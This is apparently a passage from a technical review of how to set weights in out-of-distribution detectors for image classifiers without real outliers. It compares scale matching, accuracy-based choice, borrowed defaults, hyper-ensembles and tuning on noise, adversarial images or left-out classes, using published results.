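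Before the stretch, the familiar input scores higher than the outlier, so it looks more suspicious. Afterwards, the outlier scores higher, as it should, although the images and their relative positions are the same. The value that α has to exceed falls from 0.008 to 0.002.

Rescaling the features to length one doesn't prevent this. Mahalanobis distances are relative to the spread of the training features, which differs between networks. If the features cluster more tightly, the distances are larger.

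Lee and Kang checked the prediction on 11 ImageNet networks by rescaling the feature space. Halving all lengths should quadruple the best α, and doubling them should reduce it to a quarter. Each prediction held for ten of the 11 networks. They also compared two public versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their training. The variance was about 24 times the nearest distance in one version and about 1,650 times in the other. The best α for one outlier dataset was 0.0761 for the first version and 0.0073 for the second.

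Even two implementations of the same detector on the same network can produce scores on different scales. Kim and Yoon chose α = 0.1 for a public Swin-B network. In Lee and Kang's implementation, the average variance for that network is 1,603 times the average nearest distance, so with α = 0.1 the variance term would be about 160 times as large as the distance term, and the weaker score would dominate. The likely cause is that Kim and Yoon add 0.001 to the estimated variance of every feature before computing distances, as a numerical safeguard. Swin-B has 1,024 features, and in vectors of length one their average variance cannot exceed 1/1,024, slightly less than the 0.001 added. This addition shortens the distances considerably. Lee and Kang's safeguard is proportional to the variance in the data, and changing its strength barely affected their results.

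A developer who wants to reuse a published α can first convert it to a number without units:

α without units = α · (average variance) / (average nearest distance)

Both averages come from the training data. Lee and Kang converted Kim and Yoon's recommended value this way and applied it to all 11 networks. With the converted weight, the combined score beat Mahalanobis++ on every network, with a mean AUROC of 89.03% against 87.34%. This shows that the converted weight carries over well, but not how much the conversion helped, because they did not run the unconverted value on the same networks. The best unit-free weight also still varies between networks. Among five networks that they examined closely, it was between 1.5 and 3.1 for four and about 12 for the newer ResNet-50.

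### Putting both scores on the same scale

A developer can build the conversion into the score instead of publishing a converted weight. The most common way is z-scoring, which subtracts a score's mean on ID data and divides by its standard deviation. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) combines two scores after z-scoring each. One is the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all logits, which measures confidence. To compute the other, *CORE* removes from the features the component along the predicted class's last-layer weights, then takes the cosine between the remainder and the average direction of the remainders for that class's training images. For both scores, a larger value means the input is more familiar.

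Energy typically lies between 5 and 30, while a cosine lies between −1 and 1. Suppose that on training data, energy has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 3, and the cosine has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An input with an energy of 18 and a cosine of 0.3 has a plain sum of 18.3, above the average of 15.6, so it looks familiar. After z-scoring, the two scores are +1 and −3, and their sum is −2, so the input looks suspicious. Z-scoring is equivalent to setting α, the weight on the original cosine, to the ratio of the standard deviations, here 3/0.1 = 30. If the scale of either score changes, this ratio adjusts and the ranking stays the same.

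Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters on five combinations of network and ID dataset:

| Network and ID data | Energy alone | Sum without normalization | Sum after z-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 82.1 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 80.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0 | 82.3 | 86.7 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0 | 88.1 | 90.7 |
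| Average AUROC (%) | 80.6 | 82.1 | 84.9 |

Without normalization, adding the cosine helps by at most 0.3 points on the first three networks, because differences in energy are much larger than differences in the cosine. On the last two, which are transformers, even the plain sum helps noticeably. Rescaling each score by its minimum and maximum gave an average of 84.7%, so the choice of normalization seems to matter little. On ImageNet, about 13 training images per class were enough to estimate the average directions, means and standard deviations, and using all the training data improved AUROC by at most 0.8 points.

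Adding two z-scores still involves a choice of weight, namely equal weights. Whether that is a good choice depends on the outliers. Suppose that the two scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, for ID inputs and outliers alike, and that the average outlier differs from the average ID input by δ₁ on one score and δ₂ on the other. The AUROC of the combination S₁ + αS₂ then grows with

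(δ₁ + αδ₂) / √(1 + α²)

which is largest at α = δ₂/δ₁. If both gaps equal 2, each score alone has an AUROC of 92%, and adding them raises it to 98%. If the second gap is zero, adding the second score lowers AUROC from 92% to 84%. ID data determine the standard deviations, but they contain nothing about δ₁ and δ₂.

Equal weights worked well for CORE. The combined score beat the better of its two component scores on all five networks, and Yang and colleagues found no better weight when they swept over it. Both scores were informative on their own, with average AUROCs of 80.6% and 81.3%, and they were only weakly correlated on most of the networks. A developer has less reason to expect equal weights to work well when combining a strong score with a much weaker one, such as the nearest distance and the variance in MahaVar.

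ViM, which Haoqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, matches averages instead of standard deviations. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary, measures the length R of the part of a feature vector outside them, and treats αR as the logit of an additional class, "outlier". The score is the softmax probability of that class. It ranks inputs in the same order as

αR − (energy score)

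so ViM, too, is a weighted combination of two scores. Its α is the average largest logit on training data divided by the average R. If these averages are 12 and 4, α is 3. Should R double for every input, α would halve and the ranking would stay the same.

Unlike a standard deviation, an average depends on where a score's zero lies. Adding 8 to every logit leaves the ordinary class probabilities unchanged, but it would raise the average largest logit from 12 to 20 and α from 3 to 5. Matching averages also determines only one of ViM's settings. Someone still has to choose how many directions count as main ones, and Kim and Yoon used validation outliers to choose 256 for ImageNet, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 64 for CIFAR-100. Matching averages in MahaVar would set the unit-free weight to 1, which is roughly the right size for four of the five networks Lee and Kang examined, but about a twelfth of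 the best value for the newer ResNet-50.

### A ratio in place of a sum

The remaining option is to combine the scores in a way that needs no α. VarRatio, the detector that Lee and Kang propose, uses the same two quantities as MahaVar but takes the difference of their logarithms:

S(x) = log min d_c(x) − log Var d_c(x)

Stretching all lengths by λ adds 2 log λ to the first term and 4 log λ to the second, so every input's score changes by the same amount, −2 log λ. In the last column of the table with the doubled lengths, the ratio of nearest distance to variance is smaller than before the stretch, but the outlier's ratio is still 5.4 times the familiar input's. Computing the score requires labelled training data but no outliers. Lee and Kang use it mainly as an untuned reference for judging how much of the gain from tuned detectors is real.

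Averaged over 11 ImageNet networks, VarRatio reached an AUROC of 89.08%, compared with 87.34% for Mahalanobis++, and cut FPR95 from 46.22% to 41.83%. It had the higher AUROC on all 11, but three networks account for most of the gain. AUROC rose by 9.4 points on MobileNetV3, 3.9 on ResNet-18 and 3.2 on the older ResNet-50, while the median gain was about half a point. On CIFAR-100, the average AUROC rose from 79.28% to 80.74%, but VarRatio was still worse than the plain softmax baseline at near-OOD detection, with an AUROC of 76.54% against 78.06%.

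These results also cast doubt on a rule of thumb for when to include the variance. Kim and Yoon expect it to help most when a network has at least as many features as classes, because their theory assumes that the class means are all equally far apart, which is impossible with too few features. The gains on their three ImageNet networks fit this expectation. But ResNet-18, with 512 features for 1,000 classes, had the second-largest gain of Lee and Kang's 11 networks, and the newer ResNet-50, with 2,048 features, gained only 0.2 points.

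Kim and Yoon also tried their own ratio, which needs no tuning. On ResNet-50 it had an AUROC of 88.40% and an FPR95 of 39.96%, slightly better than the 88.24% and 41.27% of the sum whose α they had tuned on outliers.

A ratio still contains a hidden weight, because log Var d_c can be multiplied by any exponent β and stretching will still not change the ranking. Setting β to 0 gives the Mahalanobis++ score, and VarRatio sets it to 1. β has no units, so they cannot be used to choose its value. To measure how much fixing β reduces performance, Lee and Kang varied it together with a second constant inside the logarithm and kept the pair that performed best for each network on the test outliers themselves. Mean AUROC rose from 89.08% to 89.63%. The median gain was 0.19 points, but three of the 11 networks gained more than a point each.

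## Setting the weight from in-distribution data alone

Scale matching sets the units of a weight, but a developer still has to decide how much each term should count. Without outliers, the most obvious guide is classification accuracy on held-out ID data. The developer can also borrow a value that worked on another task, or avoid choosing one by averaging detectors built with many values.

### Choosing by accuracy

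A developer can train the network at several values of λ and keep the one with the highest ID validation accuracy. Alternatively, they can keep the largest λ that doesn't reduce accuracy, on the theory that the extra term should have as much influence as possible.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, use the largest-weight rule to keep a classifier accurate when the data shift, rather than to detect unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, they train on handwritten zeros moved about five pixels to the left and ones moved about five pixels to the right, then test on centred digits. The training loss includes a term for modelling how the images arise. They tried 12 values for this term's coefficient and chose the largest that kept accuracy near 100%, which was 0.0001. The best version of their model that trains without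 any test images classified 82.6% of the centred digits correctly, compared with 42.9% for ordinary training, although this improvement is due to the whole method and not just the rule.

The largest-weight rule assumes that a larger weight keeps helping on unfamiliar data until accuracy starts to fall. The Outlier Exposure results of Bitterwolf and colleagues test this assumption for detection. For both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rule selects λ = 2.0 with a tolerance of half a point of accuracy, while the highest-accuracy rule selects λ = 0.1. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, 0.1 has the lowest mean FPR95 of the five values, and 2.0 is the worst for near-OOD images. With CIFAR-100, mean FPR95 is lowest at 2.0 and highest at 0.1. The accuracy figures therefore do not show which rule to use for a given dataset.

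Accuracy differences this small are also hard to measure. For a network that classifies 77% of images correctly, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 0.4 points with 10,000 validation images and 1.3 points with 1,000. The five CIFAR-100 accuracies span only 0.33 points. Testing every network on the same images makes comparisons somewhat more precise, but which network scores highest may still depend largely on which images are in the validation set.

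### Whether accurate classifiers are better detectors

The highest-accuracy rule would make more sense if accuracy and detection generally improved together. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) examined this on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, which differed only in training method. The study ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each network, using eight outlier datasets.

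Averaged over the detectors, AUROC rose with ID accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 training recipe, and then fell slightly. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. Most of the networks below it were trained to resist adversarial images, which lowers their accuracy. The rise therefore suggests that a badly weakened classifier makes a worse detector, which is little help in choosing between values of λ that all give roughly normal accuracy. In that range, a rank correlation of −0.08 means that ID accuracy explains less than 1% of the variation in AUROC ranks.

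Detectors also differed widely from the average. The fall was pronounced for ReAct and SCALE, which alter the network's activations, and absent for one detector based on class probabilities. Krumpl and colleagues compared training recipes, none designed for OOD detection, rather than values of λ. Their results therefore undermine the general assumption behind the rule but do not test the rule itself.

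Their results also help to explain why accuracy matters more for some detectors than for others. Every ID image is either correctly classified or misclassified, so for a classifier with accuracy a,

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct images against outliers) + (1 − a) · AUROC(misclassified images against outliers)

For the softmax baseline, the two AUROCs were 90.72% and 67.70%. If both stayed the same, one more point of accuracy would raise the overall AUROC by 0.23 points. For GRAM, a detector that uses statistics of the activations in many layers, the two AUROCs were 89.67% and 89.66%, so extra accuracy would add almost nothing. Even for the softmax baseline, the gain from accuracy is small compared with the direct effect λ can have on detection.

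*Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) provides a closer comparison because its method, ASCOOD, has a weighted outlier term. ASCOOD makes its own outliers by altering the pixels that matter most for each training image's class. It then trains the network to be unsure about the altered images, with λ multiplying this part of the loss. The table compares ASCOOD with ordinary training, which uses the softmax baseline as the detector. FPR95 is the share of ID images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers.

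| ID data | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, ASCOOD (%) | FPR95, ordinary (%) | FPR95, ASCOOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 92.73 | 94.20 | 58.17 | 40.76 |
| Aircraft models | 87.85 | 89.61 | 63.79 | 47.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.06 | 94.95 | 29.94 | 7.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.25 | 76.63 | 57.49 | 29.90 |
| ImageNet-100 | 87.33 | 87.27 | 41.24 | 23.12 |
| Waterbirds | 93.72 | 93.59 | 60.41 | 11.37 |
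| CelebA | 96.72 | 96.58 | 56.00 | 42.62 |

The outliers for cars and aircraft are other models of car and aircraft, and those for Waterbirds and CelebA share misleading features, such as backgrounds, with the training images. Accuracy and detection both improved on the two fine-grained datasets. On the other five, detection improved, often by a lot, but accuracy fell slightly, so a developer who chose between the two training methods by accuracy would have rejected ASCOOD. ASCOOD also standardises the network's features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of λ, but it does show that small accuracy losses can accompany large gains in detection. A rule that tolerated an accuracy loss of half a point would have accepted ASCOOD on six of the seven datasets, and a tolerance of one point would have accepted it on all seven.

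### Why accuracy cannot set a post-hoc weight

In-distribution (ID) accuracy can't help choose a weight α between two detection scores because it is the same for every α, so all values of α tie under both versions of the rule. The share of accepted ID images doesn't help either, because the threshold fixes it at 95%.

Accuracy among the *accepted* ID images does change with α, and a developer could measure it without outliers. But choosing α this way would favour scores that are good at finding classification errors, which is a different skill. In the study by Krumpl and colleagues, the softmax baseline separated correctly classified from misclassified ID images with an AUROC of 84.75%. GRAM managed 50.03%, which is guessing. Yet GRAM was the better OOD detector, with an AUROC of almost 90%, compared with about 85% for the softmax baseline at an accuracy of 76%. A developer who combined the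 two and tuned α on classification errors would give GRAM little or no weight. (GRAM's lead may owe something to the choice of outliers, since two of the four categories in the average were artificial images and simple pictures of digits and clothing.)

### Borrowing a value from another task

Using a published default, such as λ = 0.5 for Outlier Exposure, takes no tuning. Whether this is safe depends on how much the best value varies between tasks.

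Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SeTAR*, measured this for a method that improves detection by simplifying a pretrained network. SeTAR goes through the layers one at a time and tries deleting between 5% and 40% of the least important components of a weight matrix. It keeps a deletion only if this lowers a loss on ID validation images, namely the classification loss plus λ times LoCoOp's outlier term. That term uses only patches of ID images, so once λ is set, the search needs no outlier images. These are the values that Li and colleagues used:

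| Pretrained network | λ for ImageNet | λ for Pascal-VOC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-base | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| CLIP-large | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Swin-base | 0.01 | not tested |

Pascal-VOC is a collection of photographs of everyday objects, much smaller than ImageNet. λ differs by at most a factor of two between the datasets for a given network, but by a factor of 50 between networks on ImageNet.

Swapping the values between datasets raised FPR95 only slightly with CLIP-base. Using the Pascal-VOC value on ImageNet gave an FPR95 of 40.91%, compared with 40.24% for ImageNet's own value and 43.09% without SeTAR. Using the ImageNet value on Pascal-VOC gave 33.18%, compared with 32.46% for Pascal-VOC's own value and 37.24% without SeTAR. With CLIP-large, the ImageNet value also worked well on Pascal-VOC, giving 44.39%, compared with 42.57% for Pascal-VOC's own value and 52.21% without SeTAR.

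Li and colleagues write that swapped values always beat the unmodified network, but for the fourth swap, which uses the Pascal-VOC value for CLIP-large on ImageNet, they report an FPR95 of 46.73%, much worse than the 37.19% without SeTAR. This may be a misprint, because the same swap slightly improved AUROC, from 91.73% to 91.81%.

Reusing a value from a different network is riskier. With CLIP-base on ImageNet, FPR95 was 42.65% at λ = 0.15 and 43.70% at λ = 0.30, which is worse than not using SeTAR. The best λ for CLIP-large on the same dataset is higher, at 0.50.

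An example of the search by Li and colleagues shows how a small change in λ can matter. At one step, deleting 15% of the components in a layer lowered the classification loss by 0.0097 and raised the outlier loss by 0.0657. SeTAR keeps this deletion if

0.0657 · λ < 0.0097

which means λ must be below about 0.148. At λ = 0.10 the search accepted the deletion, but at λ = 0.15 it would have rejected it. This could be part of the reason why FPR95 rose by 2.4 points between those two values. A different network has different losses at every step, so there is no reason for its cut-offs to fall in the same places.

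A borrowed value also contains indirect information about outliers. Outlier Exposure chose λ = 0.5 using validation outliers, and Bitterwolf and colleagues recommended λ = 1 after seeing detection results on several outlier datasets. For CLIP-base on ImageNet, SeTAR's λ of 0.10 is the value with the lowest FPR95 on the test outliers. Reusing such a value requires no outliers, but how well it works depends on how closely the new task resembles the old one. Using this information is fine, as long as nobody describes the result as obtained without OOD data.

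### Predicting what will work from past tasks

A developer can learn from many tasks instead of borrowing from one. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this in *MetaOOD* to choose among 11 detectors. They first ran all 11 on pairs of ID and OOD datasets with known labels. A language model turned short descriptions of the datasets and detectors into lists of numbers, and a second model learned to predict a detector's performance from them. For a new pair of datasets, MetaOOD picks the detector with the highest predicted performance, without running any of them.

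All the training pairs used CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The 24 test pairs used CIFAR-100, ImageNet or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. MetaOOD's choices had a better average rank than those of 11 other selection methods, and the differences were statistically significant. Qin and colleagues write that no test dataset appeared in training, but they list the same texture dataset among both the training and the test outliers, so the test was slightly easier than it should have been.

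Always using one detector came fairly close. GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose language model that saw the descriptions but no past results, chose OpenMax every time and finished among the top three selection methods.

MetaOOD selects a detector, not a weight, but a developer could in principle treat each value of α as a separate candidate detector. They would need past results with α in unit-free form. The larger obstacle is that MetaOOD requires a description of the test data, including the outliers. A developer may know that a plant classifier will receive photographs of unfamiliar plants, but can't describe outliers that nobody has anticipated.

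### Averaging over many settings

Ding, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Deep Outlier Detection*, avoid the choice by using many settings at once. They train one model for each of m combinations of hyperparameters and average the resulting outlier scores:

S(x) = (1/m) · Σ Sᵢ(x)

They call this a hyper-ensemble. Their detectors have no classifier attached and learn what is normal from unlabelled data. One of them, GANomaly, has two loss weights among its hyperparameters. The table gives AUROC for a task in which images of the digit 4 are normal, the other nine digits are outliers, and the training data contain only normal images. The average and hyper-ensemble columns are means over three runs.

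| Detector | Settings | Worst and best setting (%) | Average setting (%) | Hyper-ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 81 | 87.41 and 98.19 | 93.12 | 95.30 |
| RDA | 324 | 81.79 and 95.96 | 88.95 | 89.39 |
| DeepSVDD | 864 | 75.75 and 96.58 | 92.37 | 95.94 |
| GANomaly | 162 | 17.49 and 95.73 | 78.26 | 86.87 |

(An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct normal inputs, and tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones poorly.)

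For all four detectors, the hyper-ensemble did better than the average setting in the grid, and so better than the expected result of choosing a setting at random. It did worse than the best setting, but identifying that setting requires labelled outliers. When the training data also contained unlabelled outliers, DeepSVDD's hyper-ensemble reached 93.07%, slightly above the 91.71% of its best single setting.

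Ding and colleagues also tried keeping the model with the lowest loss, another rule that requires no labels. This was often much worse than choosing at random. One problem arises when the settings include loss weights, because lowering the weight on a positive term lowers the total loss even if the model is no better.

Averaging scores helps most when the detectors make different mistakes and few of them are useless. Suppose many detectors have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and any two have a correlation of 0.5. If the average outlier scores two standard deviations above the average ID input on every detector, each one has an AUROC of 92%, and averaging their scores gives 98%. If half of the detectors can't separate the two groups at all, averaging gives 84%. That beats picking one detector at random, which gives 71% on average, but any of the good detectors would do better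 alone.

This may explain why averaging did poorly when Qin and colleagues compared MetaOOD with other methods, including the mean score of all 11 detectors. They suggest that consistently weak detectors dragged the average down. Their result doesn't contradict the table, because their ensemble mixed different detectors, whereas a hyper-ensemble mixes settings of the same one. It still means that a developer should leave out settings that are likely to fail, and judging which those are takes some knowledge of how the detector behaves on outliers.

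A weight in the training loss is also slow to tune. Ding and colleagues reduce training time with ROBOD, which trains autoencoders of different depths and widths together with shared parameters. When each network also used only a tenth of the data, this cut training time by 90% to 98% compared with training every network separately. But the sharing covers only depth and width, so each value of λ would still need its own training run. ROBOD also did not always improve detection. On two tasks made from CIFAR-10 photographs, its AUROCs were 59.4% and 59.2%, while single autoencoders averaged 60.3% and 59.2%.

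For a post-hoc weight, the computation is cheap but the averaging achieves nothing, because the mean of several weighted sums is itself a weighted sum:

(1/m) · Σ (S₁ + αᵢ · S₂) = S₁ + (average of the αᵢ) · S₂

A hyper-ensemble over α = 0.01, 0.1 and 1 is therefore the same detector as α = 0.37. Adding α = 10 to the grid raises the equivalent α to 2.8, so the developer still chooses a weight indirectly by choosing the grid. Standardising each combined score before averaging also leaves a sum with a single weight. Averaging an input's *ranks* across the values of α produces a different detector, but its behaviour still depends on which values are in the grid.

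## Tuning on substitute outliers

A developer who has no outliers can tune the weight on substitutes, such as random noise, altered training images or classes removed from the training data. The developer keeps the weight at which the detector best separates held-out ID data from the substitutes. How well that weight works in deployment depends on how closely the substitutes resemble the outliers that appear there.

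### Noise images

The simplest substitute outliers are images of random noise. *DICE* (2021) presents a post-hoc detector that deletes a share p of the weights in the network's last layer, starting with those that contribute least. It tunes p on images whose pixels are drawn independently from a normal distribution. From six candidate values, this procedure selected p = 0.9 for the two CIFAR datasets and p = 0.7 for ImageNet. The table gives FPR95 on the real test outliers.

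| p | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing deleted) | 26.55 | 58.41 |
| 0.1 | 21.92 | 40.25 |
| 0.3 | 21.75 | 34.70 |
| 0.5 | 21.76 | 34.58 |
| 0.7 | 21.76 | 34.75 |
| 0.9 | 21.76 | 40.10 |
| 0.99 | 57.57 | 75.79 |

Both choices performed within 0.2 points of the best value. This was easy on CIFAR-10, where all values from 0.1 to 0.9 work about equally well and tuning on noise only had to rule out 0.99. The ImageNet result is more impressive, since p = 0.9 would have been over five points worse.

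But using noise requires choosing its standard deviation, σ. Mondal and colleagues draw each pixel value from a normal distribution with a mean of 128, the middle of the usual 0–255 brightness scale, and clip values outside the scale to 0 or 255. The result is grey static at σ = 32, but at σ = 128 about a third of the values are clipped and the contrast is much harsher. They tried 32, 64 and 128 and found that the detectors' performance varied significantly with the choice, which earlier researchers had presumably made by hand.

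Noise is also a poor model of near-OOD data. A photograph of a red pepper has edges, shading and a background much like those in a photograph of an apple, and noise has none of these. If several values of a weight separate noise from ID data perfectly, tuning on noise can't determine which works best for peppers.

### Adversarial and corrupted images

An altered ID image stays much closer to the training data. One way to make such images is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss:

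x(adversarial) = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L(x, y) is the loss on image x with correct class y, and the gradient ∇ₓ L measures how the loss changes with each pixel. Only the gradient's sign matters, so on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.01, a pixel at 0.50 moves to 0.51 whether its gradient is 0.3 or 0.002, and to 0.49 if its gradient is negative.

Each shift is tiny, but they all raise the loss, so for small ε the total increase is about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. If the average absolute gradient is 0.1, shifting every value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 3.1, enough to cut the probability of the correct class from 90% to 4%.

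Mondal and colleagues tried ε = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. They describe adversarial changes as imperceptible, but a shift of 0.1 is a tenth of the brightness range and should be easy to see. They also present tuning OOD detectors on adversarial images as a new idea, although Lee and colleagues had done it in 2018. Macêdo and colleagues later used adversarial images to tune every competing detector that needed tuning, because they considered the resulting figures more realistic than those from tuning on OOD data.

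Ordinary image damage is another option. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, use ID images with speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor and so alters bright areas more than dark ones. Their familiarity score is

S(x) = τ · log Σ exp(s_c(x)/τ)

where s_c(x) is the similarity between the input's features and the direction that represents class c. The temperature τ sets how much the closest class counts against all the others. Suppose there are three classes, input A has similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and input B has 0.7 for all three. At τ = 0.1, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.81. At τ = 1, A scores 1.54 and B scores 1.80, so the order has flipped.

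Burapacheep and Li chose the τ with the highest AUROC on speckled images, which was 0.05. Their theory would have supplied a value without any substitutes, because it shows that the score tracks the density of the ID data when τ equals the training temperature, which was 0.1. In a sweep on real far-OOD images, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the best τ was also roughly the training temperature. The τ chosen on speckled images was therefore within a factor of two of the value from the theory.

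The strength of the corruption also affects which settings the tuning favours. A lightly speckled photograph of a cat still shows a cat, and most users would want the classifier to accept it. Tuning on such images as outliers favours settings that reject poor photographs of familiar things, which may do little to help the detector recognise unfamiliar things.

Some researchers mix several substitutes to be safe. The tuning set in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) includes uniform noise, averages of two ID images, images cut into 16 patches and reassembled in random order, speckled images, and images with altered colour channels. *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?* (2021) uses a similar mixture to tune ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector.

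*A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions* (Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues, 2022) gives a geometric argument for using varied substitute outliers. Combining ID images from two classes produces points between those classes, while corrupting an image produces points close around it. The method therefore pastes a patch of one image into an image of another class and then corrupts the result. It uses these images for training rather than tuning, but the argument applies to both.

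In a two-dimensional example, a network labelled some regions as familiar although they contained no training data. Their total area was 5.65 without synthetic outliers, 8.20 with combined points alone, 0.40 with corrupted points alone and 0.37 with both, so the corrupted points accounted for almost all of the reduction.

### Leaving out classes

A class removed from the training data can serve as a substitute outlier, since it consists of real photographs that the network has never seen. An early use of this idea, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (2018), divides 100 classes into five groups of 20 and trains five classifiers, each treating a different group as outliers. It still uses a small set of real OOD images to choose which version of each network to keep.

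Mondal and colleagues use left-out classes to tune post-hoc detectors and need no other outliers. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes with 5,000 training images each, their method works as follows:

1. Pick a number M of classes to leave out. They try every M from 1 to 5.
2. For each M, draw M classes at random and train a new network on the remaining ones. Ten random seeds per value of M make 5 × 10 = 50 splits and 50 networks. If M is 3 and the draw is ship, frog and truck, the network learns seven classes from 35,000 images.
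3. For each network, draw S tuning sets, each with equal numbers of images from the kept classes and the left-out classes.
4. For each M, search for the detector setting φ with the highest AUROC, averaged over the N = 10 networks and the S tuning sets of each.
5. Draw fresh tuning sets from the same classes, measure the average AUROC again for the best φ of each M, and keep the M with the highest result.
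6. Use the φ found for that M in a detector for the original network, which has learned all ten classes.

The quantity in steps 4 and 5 is

J(φ, M) = (1/N) · Σᵢ (1/S) · Σⱼ AUROC(φ; network i, tuning set j)

They maximise it by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next φ to try. The same procedure sets σ for noise images and ε for adversarial images, except that every tuning set then uses the original network.

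Averaging over networks matters because different left-out classes can favour different settings. Suppose a weight of 0.1 gives an AUROC of 90% on one split and 80% on another, while a weight of 1 gives 84% and 88%. The first split alone would favour 0.1, and the second would favour 1. The averages are 85% for 0.1 and 86% for 1, so the method picks 1.

With M = 1, ten independent random draws also cover only six or seven of the ten classes on average, so the others never serve as outliers.

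Training uses the most compute. The grids of Mondal and colleagues require training 80 networks for CIFAR-100 and 30 for each architecture on the full ImageNet. Based on the CIFAR-100 training times that Lee and Kang report for one graphics card, 80 networks would take about 11 hours for a small ResNet-18 and 76 hours for a large WideResNet.

That is manageable for a post-hoc weight, but trying five values of a training-loss weight λ would take 250 networks for CIFAR-10.

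### Results by number of settings

Mondal and colleagues tested five detectors, three of which have one number to tune. Of these three, ReAct clips large activations, ASH removes a percentage of the smallest activations and sets the rest to a common value, and KNN measures the distance to the K-th nearest training example. The other two are VRA, which sets low activations to zero, adds a constant to intermediate ones and clips high ones, and PLF, which replaces each activation according to a curve made of three straight segments.

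The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged from their results over six outlier datasets for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet with a ResNet-50.

| Detector | Numbers to tune | CIFAR-100: noise | CIFAR-100: adversarial | CIFAR-100: left-out classes | ImageNet: noise | ImageNet: adversarial | ImageNet: left-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 76.8 | 79.2 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 86.6 |
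| ASH | 1 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| KNN | 1 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 71.4 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| VRA | 3 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 85.2 |
| PLF | 7 | 67.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 86.4 |

Left-out classes were the best substitute outliers for VRA and PLF on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, they beat noise by 12 and 13 points, but beat adversarial images by less than two. For the detectors with one number to tune, no substitute was consistently best.

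Mondal and colleagues suggest that detectors with more settings can overfit to noise or adversarial images, which is consistent with most of the table. A detector with seven settings can easily fit some quirk of noise that photographs don't share. But tuning on noise can also hurt a detector with only one setting. Tuning K this way made KNN 11 points worse on ImageNet.

Tuning on noise also made the more flexible detectors erratic. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and photographs of places as outliers, VRA tuned on noise averaged an AUROC of 71.74%, with a standard deviation of 16.20 points. When tuned on left-out classes, it averaged 88.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.66 points.

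Counting wins gives a similar but rougher result. Across all the tests, each detector has 12 comparisons with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, and 15 with ImageNet or its 200-class version.

| Detector | Left-out classes best, CIFAR (of 12) | Left-out classes best, ImageNet (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 9 | 4 |
| ASH | 4 | 0 |
| KNN | 10 | 5 |
| VRA | 10 | 7 |
| PLF | 10 | 12 |

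These counts come from the AUROC figures, which don't always match the text. Mondal and colleagues write that left-out classes were best for PLF on all five outlier datasets with the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but in their figures this holds for only three, and noise did better on the other two. The counts also don't reflect the size of the wins. KNN's six wins on CIFAR-10 were all by less than 0.1 points.

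### Comparison with real outliers

Mondal and colleagues also compared their method with the tuning that the OpenOOD benchmark prescribes, which uses real photographs. They conclude that left-out classes cause no appreciable loss of performance. That is true for many of the results but not for the detectors that gained most over noise and adversarial tuning. These are the AUROCs of PLF and VRA on ImageNet with a ResNet-50:

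| Tuning outliers | PLF, near-OOD (%) | PLF, far-OOD (%) | VRA, near-OOD (%) | VRA, far-OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 71.24 | 93.38 | 67.80 | 92.02 |
| Adversarial images | 75.00 | 90.26 | 75.98 | 87.99 |
| Left-out classes | 78.08 | 91.90 | 75.29 | 91.85 |
| Real photographs | 76.82 | 95.27 | 77.75 | 94.89 |

For PLF on far-OOD data, tuning on left-out classes instead of real photographs lowered AUROC from 95.27% to 91.90%, so the share of ID–OOD pairs that the detector ranks wrongly rose from 4.7% to 8.1%. Even noise did better than left-out classes. On near-OOD data, left-out classes did better than real photographs, and noise did much worse than both.

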